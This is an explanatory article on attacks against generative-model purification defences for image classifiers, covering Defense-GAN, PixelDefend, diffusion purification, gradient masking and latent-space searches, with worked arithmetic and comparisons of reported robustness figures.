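# Testing defences built on generative models: latent-space attacks, gradient attacks and gradient masking

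## Defences that rebuild the input with a generative model

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make an accurate classifier mislabel images that look unaltered to a person. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and places a generative model in front of it. This second network has learned to produce images like those in a training set. It rebuilds the incoming image, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version. Researchers call the rebuilding step purification.

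Purification is attractive because it can protect an existing classifier. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Nie, Guo and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that this usually takes more computation than ordinary training and mostly protects against the attack used in training. Early purifiers, from 2017 and 2018, used several kinds of generative model, but diffusion models are now the usual choice. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on the web pages that AI agents work from.

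### The attacker and the distance limit

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original image x and for which c(x′) ≠ c\*(x), where c(x′) is the class the classifier gives to x′ and c\*(x) is the true class of x. This definition assumes that the alteration has not changed the true class. The attacker may choose any x′ within a distance ε (epsilon) of x, and this limit is meant to keep the true class the same.

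Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the pixel scale and the norm, which is a way of measuring distance. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. A common limit for small colour photographs is an L∞ distance of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that some papers use.

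A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the generative model, the weights of both, and how the defence combines them. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random numbers that the defence draws at test time, though the attacker still knows their distribution. This knowledge allows an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence after that defence has been finalised. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically trains a substitute classifier, then creates attacks against it that may also fool the real system. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly when the attacker can make any change within the allowed limit.

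The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the true class, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel how fast the loss would rise if the pixel grew brighter. With an L∞ limit, one step is

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(gradient) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves every pixel that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted value.

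Suppose an attack on a three-pixel image with brightnesses (120, 64, 253) has a limit of ε = 8 and a step size of 3. After some steps it has reached (127, 60, 254), where the gradient is (0.4, −0.02, 0.9). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it adds 3 to the outer pixels and subtracts 3 from the middle one, giving (130, 57, 257). The left pixel may not exceed 120 + 8, so the attack lowers it to 128. The middle pixel is within 8 of its original value and stays at 57. The right pixel is also within 8 of its original value, but brightness cannot exceed 255, so the attack lowers it to 255. The next step starts from (128, 57, 255).

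The number of attack steps varies widely between evaluations. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used ten steps of size 1 for ε = 8, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their own attacks. Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) tested one on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy from 95.3 percent to zero.

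### How Defense-GAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short vector of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z), while the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. After training, the defence keeps only the generator. The range of G is the set of images it can produce. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) used codes of 32 numbers for images of handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels. The range of this generator has at most 32 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space, so almost every possible image lies outside it.

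Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a defence on this fact. They trained a GAN on clean images only, expecting clean inputs to lie close to the range and attacked inputs to lie further off. For each input x the defence then does the following:

1. It draws ten latent codes at random.
2. From each code it takes 200 steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared L2 distance between the generated image and the input. The input stays fixed and only z moves.
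3. It compares the ten reconstructions and keeps the closest, G(z\*).
4. It passes G(z\*) to the classifier and discards x.

Steps 1 to 3 approximate a projection, which replaces x with the nearest image in the range. (PGD's return to the distance limit is also called a projection, but it is a separate operation.) No formula gives the nearest image, and the distance has many local minima, so the defence runs the descent from ten starting points. On clean digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten numerals, 100 descent steps gave 70 percent accuracy with one start, 98 percent with ten and 99.7 percent with twenty.

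Too many descent steps can reduce Defense-GAN's accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the digits with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient, computed here on a substitute classifier. Accuracy rose from 80 percent with 25 descent steps to 93 percent with 400, then fell to 91 percent with 1,600. They think a long search begins to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. Defense-GAN therefore stops its search early, and an evaluator should not treat it as an exact projection.

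Defense-GAN's published white-box results were strong. FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut one undefended digit classifier's accuracy from 99.7 to 21.7 percent, but the same classifier kept 98.8 percent accuracy with Defense-GAN in front of it. Athalye and colleagues partly broke the defence within months.

### Other ways of rebuilding the image

PixelDefend rebuilds the input with a PixelCNN, a generative model that has no latent code. The model predicts each colour value from the values before it and so assigns a probability to any image. The defence goes through the input row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable one in a window around the original, which keeps the result close to the input. On CIFAR-10, the window extends 16 levels either way.

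An encoder can replace the search. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reproduces it, trained on clean images. One pass through this "reformer" is meant to remove small perturbations, while separate detectors reject inputs that look too unlike the training data. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a distribution over latent codes and whose decoder acts as the generator. It was trained to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, using twelve attacked versions of every training image. It ran about 50 times faster than Defense-GAN, but it is less general than the other purifiers because its training depends on particular attacks.

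Analysis by synthesis removes the separate classifier. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one VAE for each digit. The method tries 8,000 random codes in each VAE, improves the best of them with 50 steps of gradient descent, and scores how well that VAE accounts for the image. It then picks the digit whose VAE scores highest. Schott and colleagues chose this design because they thought projection defences were obviously flawed, since the classifier behind the projection is as vulnerable as before.

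Hill and colleagues purify with Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards likely images. An energy-based model assigns each image X a number U(X), low for images that resemble the training data, and the purifier repeats the update

X_next = X − (τ²/2) · ∇U(X) + τ · Z,

where τ is a step size and Z is fresh Gaussian noise. Up to 100 updates gave almost no robustness. They settled on 1,500, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 95 to 84 percent.

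Diffusion purification, or DiffPure, also relies on noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. Nie and colleagues first mix the input x with noise, computing √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, and then use the model to remove the noise. With a = 0.81, for example, the image keeps nine tenths of its amplitude and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.44, much larger than a perturbation of a few hundredths. The defence needs enough noise to remove the perturbation without destroying the content that identifies the class.

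The theory gives that choice only limited support. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases, but this guarantees nothing for a given image. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That bound is smallest when no noise is added, where it equals the size of the attacker's perturbation. It limits the damage that purification does to an image but does not show that purification removes the attack.

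### The off-manifold hypothesis

All these defences rely on the off-manifold hypothesis. Natural images fill only a thin region, the data manifold, within the space of possible pixel combinations. According to this hypothesis, adversarial examples lie just outside that region, where the classifier had no training data. If so, moving the image back onto the manifold should restore the right label.

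Song and colleagues found some support for the idea that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. Five methods of perturbing CIFAR-10 images by 8 levels out of 255 all lowered the probability that their PixelCNN assigned to the images. But one of the five was random noise, which left an undefended classifier with 87 percent accuracy, while an iterative gradient attack of the same size reduced its accuracy to zero. Distance from the manifold therefore cannot by itself explain why the classifier fails.

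Classifiers also misclassify some inputs that lie on the data manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used artificial data that lie on spheres, so the manifold is known exactly. Its attack returned the input to the sphere after every PGD step and still found errors. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but also describes how to compute ones that stay on it by following gradients through a learned generative model. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. For real photographs, these experiments only approximate the manifold, so the comparison is rough.

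Even if the off-manifold hypothesis holds, a purifier also needs a generator whose range matches the manifold, and the nearest image in that range has to belong to the original class. Chen and colleagues found that many of the images Defense-GAN produced from successful attacks were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They call codes that yield images unlike any training data "holes" in the latent space, and their attempts to exclude such codes failed. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples, and that defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis have a poor record.

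### What an attack can establish

A claim of robustness covers every image within the limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an L∞ limit of 8 allows up to 17 levels for each, which gives about 10^3780 candidates. An attack can check only a tiny fraction of them, guided by gradients or some other signal.

Finding one misclassified image within the limit proves that the system is not robust at that test image, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack may succeed. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that one attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images, another breaks 350, and 150 of these images fall to both. Together the attacks break 600 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40 percent, whereas the attacks taken separately give upper bounds of 60 and 65 percent. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting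 this way, using the best attack for each image.

PixelDefend shows how loose such a bound can be. Song and colleagues reported 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with an ordinary classifier behind the purifier. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9 percent at essentially the same limit using BPDA, which runs the real purifier on the forward pass but uses a simpler function's derivative on the backward pass. They had to use a close relative of the original PixelCNN, for which trained weights were available, but that change is unlikely to explain a 37-point drop.

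To refute a robustness claim, an attack must use the same norm and ε, rely on no more knowledge than the claim allows the attacker, and leave the true class unchanged. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. For analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound for each image, assuming that their search finds the best latent code.

### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because the system is robust or because the gradient it follows is useless. In the second case, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the attack cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from how a defence is built, and they found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference. It takes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the computation contains a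 jump. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Purification can produce all three, as the designs above show.

| Defence | Jumps | Random draws | Length of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Choice of the best of 10 reconstructions | Starting codes | 200 descent steps |
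| PixelDefend | Choice of the most probable value at each position | None | 3,072 choices in sequence on CIFAR-10 |
| MagNet, one autoencoder | None | None | One pass |
| Analysis by synthesis | Choice of the best of 8,000 codes per class | Candidate codes | 50 descent steps |
| Langevin purification | None | Noise at every update | 1,500 updates |
| Diffusion purification | None | Noise at the start and during denoising | One network pass per denoising step |

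A jump hinders a gradient attack because a tiny change in the input either leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative carries no information about it, or switches the choice and changes the output abruptly. Randomness misleads an attacker who uses a single random draw, because the resulting step may help only against that draw. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws.

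The effect of length is clearest in Langevin purification, where the input enters only at the first update, so its gradient must pass back through all 1,500 updates. If each update shrank the gradient by one percent, about three ten-millionths of it would remain at the end. If each enlarged it by one percent, it would grow about three-million-fold. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can work with a small gradient, but not with one swamped by rounding errors. Song and colleagues attacked PixelDefend after unrolling it into a single deep network, but the gradients vanished and the "attacked" images were identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find. They also argued that the attack was slow, taking about ten hours for 100 images. Athalye and colleagues reject arguments based on computing time, since a slower attack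 does not make a defence more robust.

The problem also affects later defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which obfuscated gradients caused AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

MagNet's plain autoencoder has none of these obstacles, and Meng and Chen reported that a white-box attack on their reformer succeeded every time. Samangouei and colleagues wrote that Defense-GAN was more robust than MagNet, especially against white-box attacks, because it finds the latent code by gradient descent rather than with an encoder. But the descent loop also makes the gradient hard to compute, so their comparison does not show whether Defense-GAN was a stronger defence or the attack on it was weaker.

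## How an attack searches the latent space

An attack that treats Defense-GAN as one long network must pass its gradient back through 200 steps of gradient descent. Samangouei and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack this way, which trades off perturbation size against success. On MNIST, accuracy under attack stayed between 91.6 and 98.9 percent, depending on the classifier. The attack had no limit on perturbation size and should have succeeded almost every time, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that the long computation had made the gradient unusable.

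A latent search optimises the latent code z instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image G(z) in the generator's range. An exact projection would leave G(z) unchanged, because G(z) is its own nearest image in the range. The attacker can therefore skip the projection and its descent loop, and compute a gradient through only the generator and the classifier, which take one pass each.

Athalye and colleagues call the general method reparameterisation. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier does not alter, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can get the defended system's gradient by differentiating f(h(z)). For Defense-GAN, h is the generator.

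A latent search can reach only images in the generator's range. The closest of these to a test image x is the projection of x. If the projection lies beyond the distance limit, the search must fail on x, though a pixel attack might still succeed.

### The nearest misclassified image in the range

Athalye and colleagues first asked how Defense-GAN would fare if its projection were exact. For each test image x they minimised, over z,

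‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

The first term keeps the generated image close to x. The second is an attack loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong class (the opposite sign to the loss in PGD, because this search goes downhill). The constant c sets the exchange rate between them. The search has three steps:

1. Find the projection of x by gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖² alone, and keep its code.
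2. From that code, take 50,000 gradient steps on the full objective.
3. Submit G(z) as the adversarial image.

Each image took less than a minute. If c is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the image moves further from x than necessary. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same objective as part of a longer attack and adjust this weight automatically, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

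For every test image, the search found a misclassified image in the generator's range. The mean distance from the original was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an attack on the undefended classifier. These are L2 distances divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the full distances are about 2.1 and 1.45. An exact projection would have made the attacker's average perturbation 46 percent larger, but adversarial examples would still have existed. On this basis, Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of the principle behind Defense-GAN at 0 percent. However, the search had no fixed distance limit, and the mean does not show how many images would have stayed within one.

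### Why these images do not fool the real Defense-GAN

The real defence is not given the code that produced the attacker's image. Its gradient descent stops at a different code, whose image resembles G(z) but does not match it. Athalye and colleagues found that this difference was enough to make the attack fail.

The objective makes the problem worse because it favours images that are only just misclassified. Suppose the wrong class outscores the true class by 0.2 at G(z), and this lead shrinks by 1 for every unit of L2 distance back towards x. A reconstruction 0.3 units back towards x then gets the right label. The attacker could move further into the wrong class, but the first term of the objective penalises the extra distance.

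Athalye and colleagues attacked the actual defence with BPDA, which reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55 percent. The largest distance among the successful attacks was 0.0051, or about 4.0 before division by the number of pixels. The 55 percent figure is therefore an upper bound on the actual defence's robust accuracy, whereas the 0 percent figure applies to an idealised version that nobody had built.

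Chen and colleagues use the nearest-image search in a way that does not require the projection to be exact. They run an attack on the pixels from two starting points, the search's result and the unaltered image, and keep the final image with the smaller distortion. The pixel attack uses the defence's actual reconstructions, so it can correct a starting image that the projection would have moved back to the right class.

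### Searching for a pair of images

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) independently developed almost the same defence as Defense-GAN. Its method, Invert and Classify, also rejects any input that lies at a distance of η (eta) or more from its reconstruction. Samangouei and colleagues also proposed using this distance to detect attacks. Images found by a latent search are hard to detect this way because they lie in the generator's range, whereas real photographs and digits usually lie slightly outside it.

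The rejection rule makes it possible to describe every successful attack in terms of generated images alone. Let x be a clean image and x′ the attacker's version, with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Suppose that the defence accepts both and reconstructs them as G(z) and G(z′). Each reconstruction is then within η of its input. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points (the triangle inequality), so

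‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

For instance, with η = 1 and ε = 0.5, any attack that changes the label must produce two reconstructions that are at most 2.5 apart and have different labels. The argument holds whenever both reconstructions pass the rejection test, even if the projection is not exact. It fails for a version of Defense-GAN that accepts every input, because that version has no fixed η.

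Ilyas and colleagues search for these pairs directly. If C(G(z)) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives to G(z), they maximise

‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ (2η + ε)².

The paper's 2017 version set the limit at η, which the derivation does not support. A 2019 revision uses 2η + ε. The paper calls the attack "overpowered" because it may choose both images, whereas a real attacker has to start from a given x and cannot choose where x is projected.

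The attack enforces the limit by adding λ · (‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² − (2η + ε)²) to the objective, where the multiplier λ is never positive. It alternates between changing the two codes to raise the total and changing λ to lower it. When the images are too far apart, the expression in brackets is positive, so λ becomes more negative and the penalty for the extra distance grows until the codes move closer together.

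They tested the search on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a classifier that predicts gender. The squared distance between the two images in a pair could be at most about 2.46, summed over the 12,288 colour values of a 64 × 64 image. That is an average squared difference of 0.0002 per value. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical change is about 0.014, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. After 10,000 iterations, 93 percent of the pairs counted as close enough, and the classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57 percent of those. The cut-off for "close enough" was an average squared difference of 0.0005, two and a half times the stated limit, so some of these pairs may be further apart than the derivation allows.

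None of the pairs fooled the complete defence. When Ilyas and colleagues also passed the images through the projection, the classifier gave both images in each pair the same label. They think this happened because the projection did not recover the exact codes. One of their tables contradicts the text, listing 0 percent accuracy under the pair attack for the classifier with the projection in front of it. The text is more credible because it matches what Athalye and colleagues found when they tried images from the range on Defense-GAN.

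The failure is consistent with the derivation, which shows that every successful attack on the defence yields a nearby pair with different labels, but not that every such pair yields an attack. For a pair to yield an attack, a real image must lie close to one member, and the projection must land on the other member or on something that the classifier gives the same label as the other member. Ilyas and colleagues used the pairs to retrain the classifier rather than rely on the projection's errors for security.

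### What a small maximum would prove

Ilyas and colleagues describe the value of the pair problem as an upper bound on the damage any attack can do to the defence. If the maximum is small, no attack within ε can change the classifier's output much, however the attacker finds it. This would be a guarantee, which a failed attack cannot give.

The guarantee requires the true maximum over all pairs of codes, but gradient ascent on a neural network returns one pair, and the value at that pair is only a lower bound on the maximum. For a classifier with two classes, the squared difference between two outputs can be anything from 0 to 2. If the search stops at 0.1, the maximum could still be 1.8 at a pair the search never reached. A large value means the search has found a bad pair, but a small value is as ambiguous as any other failed attack. A guarantee would require a method that bounds the maximum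 from above.

Even the true maximum would limit only the change in the probabilities, which does not by itself prevent the label from changing. With two classes, if the probability of the first moves from p to q, the squared difference is 2(p − q)². An image classified with probability 0.9 has to fall below 0.5 to change its label, which requires a squared difference of more than 0.32, so a proven maximum of 0.3 would protect it. The same maximum would not protect an image classified with probability 0.51, because its label can change at a squared difference just above 0.0002.

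KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. On CelebA, retraining on latent pairs reduced the average KL divergence between the two outputs from 2.47 to 0.08, but the classifier still gave different labels to 22 percent of the pairs. Retraining had made the classifier less confident near the boundary between the classes but had not removed the boundary.

### Searching around a real image with added noise

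The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* also contains an attack on Defense-GAN itself. It fixes one end of the pair at a real test image x, searches for a single code z, and requires the generated image to remain misclassified when random noise shifts it. Ilyas and colleagues maximise the average, over random noise τ, of

L(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖) subject to ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051.

L is the margin, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so a positive L means the image is misclassified. Dividing the Gaussian noise τ by its length gives a random direction, and σ (sigma) sets how far the image moves in that direction. The distance limit is the value Athalye and colleagues reported for their BPDA attack.

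The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find the code z\* whose image is nearest to x.
2. Set z to z\* and give a multiplier λ a starting size of 1,000.
3. Draw 100 noise directions, add each to G(z), and compute the margin for all 100 noisy images.
4. Compute the slack, 0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖/784, which is negative if the image is too far from x. Multiply it by λ and add it to the margin term.
5. Move z up the gradient of this total and λ down its gradient.
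6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the chosen number of steps, then start again from z\*. Of the finished runs, keep the one with the highest average margin under noise.

Each update to λ uses the gradient of the total with respect to λ, which is the slack, and a step size of 10,000. If λ is 1,000 and the image is at a distance of 0.0061, the slack is −0.001 and λ rises to 1,010, which penalises excess distance more heavily at the next step. If the image is at 0.0041, λ falls to 990 and the search can give more weight to the margin. This adjustment replaces the constant c of the nearest-image search, and the target is a fixed limit instead of the smallest possible distance.

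Anyone who re-implements the attack has to settle some details. The published pseudocode has no step to keep the multiplier from becoming negative, and the total would then reward distance. The pseudocode also adds up the 100 margins where the formula averages them, which makes the distance term a hundred times weaker relative to the margin term. The appendix gives the starting multiplier as −1,000, which makes sense only under the opposite sign convention. The attacker also needs to measure the distance of the final image, because a multiplier discourages violations of the limit but doesn't rule them out. Ilyas and colleagues state that their images satisfy the limit.

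The noise simulates the error of the projection. Suppose two candidate images are both within the limit. The first has a margin of 6 at its exact position but −2 at most points half a unit away, because it lies in a narrow pocket of misclassification. The second has a margin of 3 at its exact position and about 2.5 half a unit away. A search without noise selects the first image, but Defense-GAN then reconstructs it slightly to one side and labels it correctly. With σ = 0.5, the average margins are about −2 and 2.5, so the search selects the second image, which remains misclassified after a small shift. Averaging helps because such pockets exist. If the margin changed linearly in every direction, the noise would cancel out and the average would equal the margin at the centre.

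An attacker could run the real projection at every step instead of the substitute, but this would take far more compute. With 20 starts of 20,000 steps each, one projection takes 400,000 descent steps, while a hundred noisy copies of a small image take a hundred passes through a small classifier. However, the substitute is crude. Random noise can match the size of Defense-GAN's projection error but not its direction, because the error leads from one generated image to another, while noise in 784 dimensions points almost entirely out of the generator's range.

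Besides the noise, this attack differs from the nearest-image search in its objective. That search looked for the smallest distance at which the label changes, whereas this one uses the whole distance allowance to maximise the margin, which would make the images harder to repair even without noise. Comparing the two attacks therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the noise.

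### The results on Defense-GAN

Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack against two configurations of the defence. One used the long projection they attribute to Athalye and colleagues, and the other used the settings Samangouei and colleagues published.

| Attack | Projection in the defence | Noise length σ | Accuracy left on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | No added noise | 55% |
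| Latent search with noise, Ilyas and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.5 | 3% |
| Latent search with noise, Ilyas and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 starts | Six values from 1 to 3.5, searched for each image | 5% |

Against the long projection, the search fooled the defence on 97 percent of the 10,000 test images. BPDA had left the same defence with 55 percent accuracy, so the fall to 3 percent reflects a better attack. More than half of the test images had looked robust only because BPDA had failed on them.

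The published defence uses a hundredth as many descent steps and half as many starting points. The descent often stops well short of the nearest image, so the reconstructions vary considerably between runs. Ilyas and colleagues responded by trying larger noise, with σ = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The largest value is close to the distance allowance of 4.0 and corresponds to a typical change of 0.125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An image that stays misclassified under noise of that size must be well inside the wrong class.

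The 5 percent figure needs more caution than the 3 percent figure, because searching over six noise lengths for each image gives the attacker several tries at a random defence. Suppose that each of the six resulting images fools Defense-GAN on 40 percent of its runs, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 percent. If the evaluator runs each of the six once and counts the original image as broken when any succeeds, the reported accuracy will be about 5 percent, even though the defence classifies each of the six correctly on 60 percent of runs. Retesting the chosen images with fresh random starts would show whether they still fool the defence, but Ilyas and colleagues do not describe such a test. The attack on the long projection had no extra tries, because it used a single σ and chose between its runs by the attacker's own noisy margin, without testing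 them on the defence.

Later accounts often confuse the two searches when reporting these numbers. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the Robust Manifold Defense broke Defense-GAN by searching the generator's manifold for worst-case perturbations, and does not distinguish the pair search from the search around a test image. The original wording is partly responsible, because Ilyas and colleagues call their attack on Defense-GAN a combination of the overpowered attack and EOT, and credit a search over pairs in their conclusion. But the 3 percent result comes from the search around real images with added noise, in which the algorithm optimises one code and keeps the real image x fixed. The pair search chooses both images freely, so it produces no accuracy on a test set, and its CelebA pairs did not fool the defence.

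### Limits on the pixels and limits on the code

All the searches on Defense-GAN change codes but measure distance between images. More recently, in *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) do the same with a much larger generative model, the VAE from the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. They encode a photograph, change its code for 150 steps to fool one classifier, and then test the decoded image on other classifiers and on defences, including DiffPure. The search averages over random resizing and cropping, just as Ilyas and colleagues average over noise, because the decoded image must still work after preprocessing by systems the attacker has not seen.

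PGD clips pixels after every step to keep the image within the distance limit. Shaar and colleagues explain that a latent search cannot do the same, because clipping the decoded image and encoding it again does not preserve the structure of the code, and clipping the code does not correspond to any fixed limit on the pixels. They therefore add a penalty equal to ten times the average amount by which colour values exceed the limit of 16/255.

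An average penalty enforces an L∞ limit poorly, because a single pixel can break the limit. If one colour value in a hundred overshoots by 0.02, or about five brightness levels, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.002. A classification loss can easily be a thousand times larger. An evaluator who uses such a penalty therefore has to measure the largest pixel change in each final image before counting it as a success. Clipping the final image would enforce the limit, but the clipped image might no longer lie in the generator's range, and a projection might then alter it.

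An attack can also limit the change to the code. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, run PGD in the latent space and keep the code within a distance of ρ (rho) times the square root of its length from where it started. Their MNIST codes have 64 numbers, so ρ = 0.5 allows the code to move a distance of 4. Nothing limits how much the pixels change. They aim to measure how well a classifier handles plausible variations of an image, such as a different stroke or facial feature. A limit on the code suits this aim because it corresponds to how probable the variation is under the generative model.

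Classifiers rank differently under a limit on the code than under a limit on the pixels. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared five classifiers on each of three image collections and found that robustness to code changes was associated with accuracy on clean images, not with robustness to pixel changes. However, the smallest code changes that fooled pixel-robust classifiers produced images further from the original in pixel distance than those that fooled the other classifiers. A successful attack under a limit on the code therefore cannot refute a claim about an L2 or L∞ limit until the evaluator has decoded the image and measured its distance from x.

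## The distance limit, and images that change class

An altered image is an adversarial example only if its true class has stayed the same, and the distance limit should ensure this. A handwritten 3 with faint noise added is still a 3. A latent search, however, moves through a space of plausible digits and can gradually turn a 3 into a 5. If people would read the final image as a 5 and the defence labels it 5, the defence is correct, but an evaluator who compares that label with the original one will still count the attack as successful.

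Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, object to the L2 limit in the latent search of Ilyas and colleagues. They found that the search fooled their versions of Defense-VAE, which they had trained differently, more often than the original. They argue that an L2 limit suits pixel attacks because it keeps the perturbation from becoming visible noise, but that it fails for latent searches. In their view, these searches exploit how poorly the L2 norm tracks what people see, so the attacked image often looks like another class. Their example is an MNIST digit and its attacked version, 3.8232 apart in L2 distance, and they write that many more exist.

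Morlock and Wang call this effect class transmutation. It makes accuracy under a latent search hard to interpret, because nobody knows which images have changed class. Adversarial training on such images could also teach a classifier wrong labels. Morlock and Wang suggest a tighter L2 limit or a different metric, but leave the problem open.

One printed pair does not show how often the search changes the class. Morlock and Wang report no count and no labels from independent raters. The objection would also help excuse a poor result for their own defence, but the attack's distance limit is large enough to make the objection plausible.

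### What a limit of 0.0051 amounts to

The search's limit of 0.0051 is an L2 norm divided by 784, the number of pixels, so the undivided norm is 4.0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing 16 pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 4, because √16 = 4. Sixteen pixels can form a stroke eight pixels long and two wide, which is roughly enough to turn a 1 into a 7 by adding a bar.

Papers normalise L2 distances differently, so the same number can describe very different changes. Athalye and colleagues define theirs as "root-mean-square distortion normalized by the total number of pixels", which is ambiguous. A root-mean-square change is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for these 784-pixel images, so 0.0051 would correspond to an L2 norm of only 0.14. But their appendix gives one distance as both 0.0019 and 1.45, which shows that they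 divide the L2 norm by the number of pixels, because 1.45 divided by 784 is about 0.0019, while 1.45 divided by 28 is 0.052. Buzhinsky and colleagues divide by the square root, so their distances need a different conversion. A paper should state its formula, image size and pixel scale wherever it reports a distance.

Distances also depend on the pixel scale. Chen and colleagues let brightness run from −1 to 1, twice the range of the 0 to 1 scale, so a reader has to halve their distances before comparing them with the others. Against Defense-GAN with 32-number codes, their attack needed a mean L2 distance of 5.57 and BPDA needed 7.13, or about 2.8 and 3.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. The comparison remains rough because their images measure 32 × 32 pixels and their task has only two classes, 3 and 5, so the attacker cannot pick the nearest of nine wrong digits.

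The table puts the other MNIST distances on one scale. The entry for Morlock and Wang assumes that their pixels also run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | L2 norm | Divided by 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean needed to fool an undefended classifier, Athalye and colleagues | 1.45 | 0.0019 |
| Limit for training and testing their own classifier, Ilyas and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.0019 |
| Mean to the misclassified images found in the generator's range, Athalye and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.0027 |
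| Wider test limit for their own classifier, Ilyas and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.0032 |
| Example of a changed digit, Morlock and Wang | 3.82 | 0.0049 |
| Limit for the latent search on Defense-GAN, Ilyas and colleagues | 4.0 | 0.0051 |

The limit for Defense-GAN is nearly three times the mean distance that fools an undefended classifier. It is also far above the limits Ilyas and colleagues set for their own classifier, which keeps 96 percent accuracy under PGD at a limit of 1.5 and 95 percent at 2.5. They report no result for it at 4.0.

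### What the 3 percent result still shows

The latent search used a distortion limit of 4.0, taken from the BPDA attack, but the two papers describe this figure differently. Athalye and colleagues give it as 0.0051 and call it the maximum distortion among their successful attacks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that it was an average, which they adopted as their own maximum. The two attacks had the same limit if the figure was a maximum, but the latent search had the stricter one if it was an average, because some of BPDA's successful attacks would then have exceeded 4.0. In either case, a looser limit cannot explain why the latent search fooled Defense-GAN on 97 percent of test images while BPDA fooled it on 45 percent.

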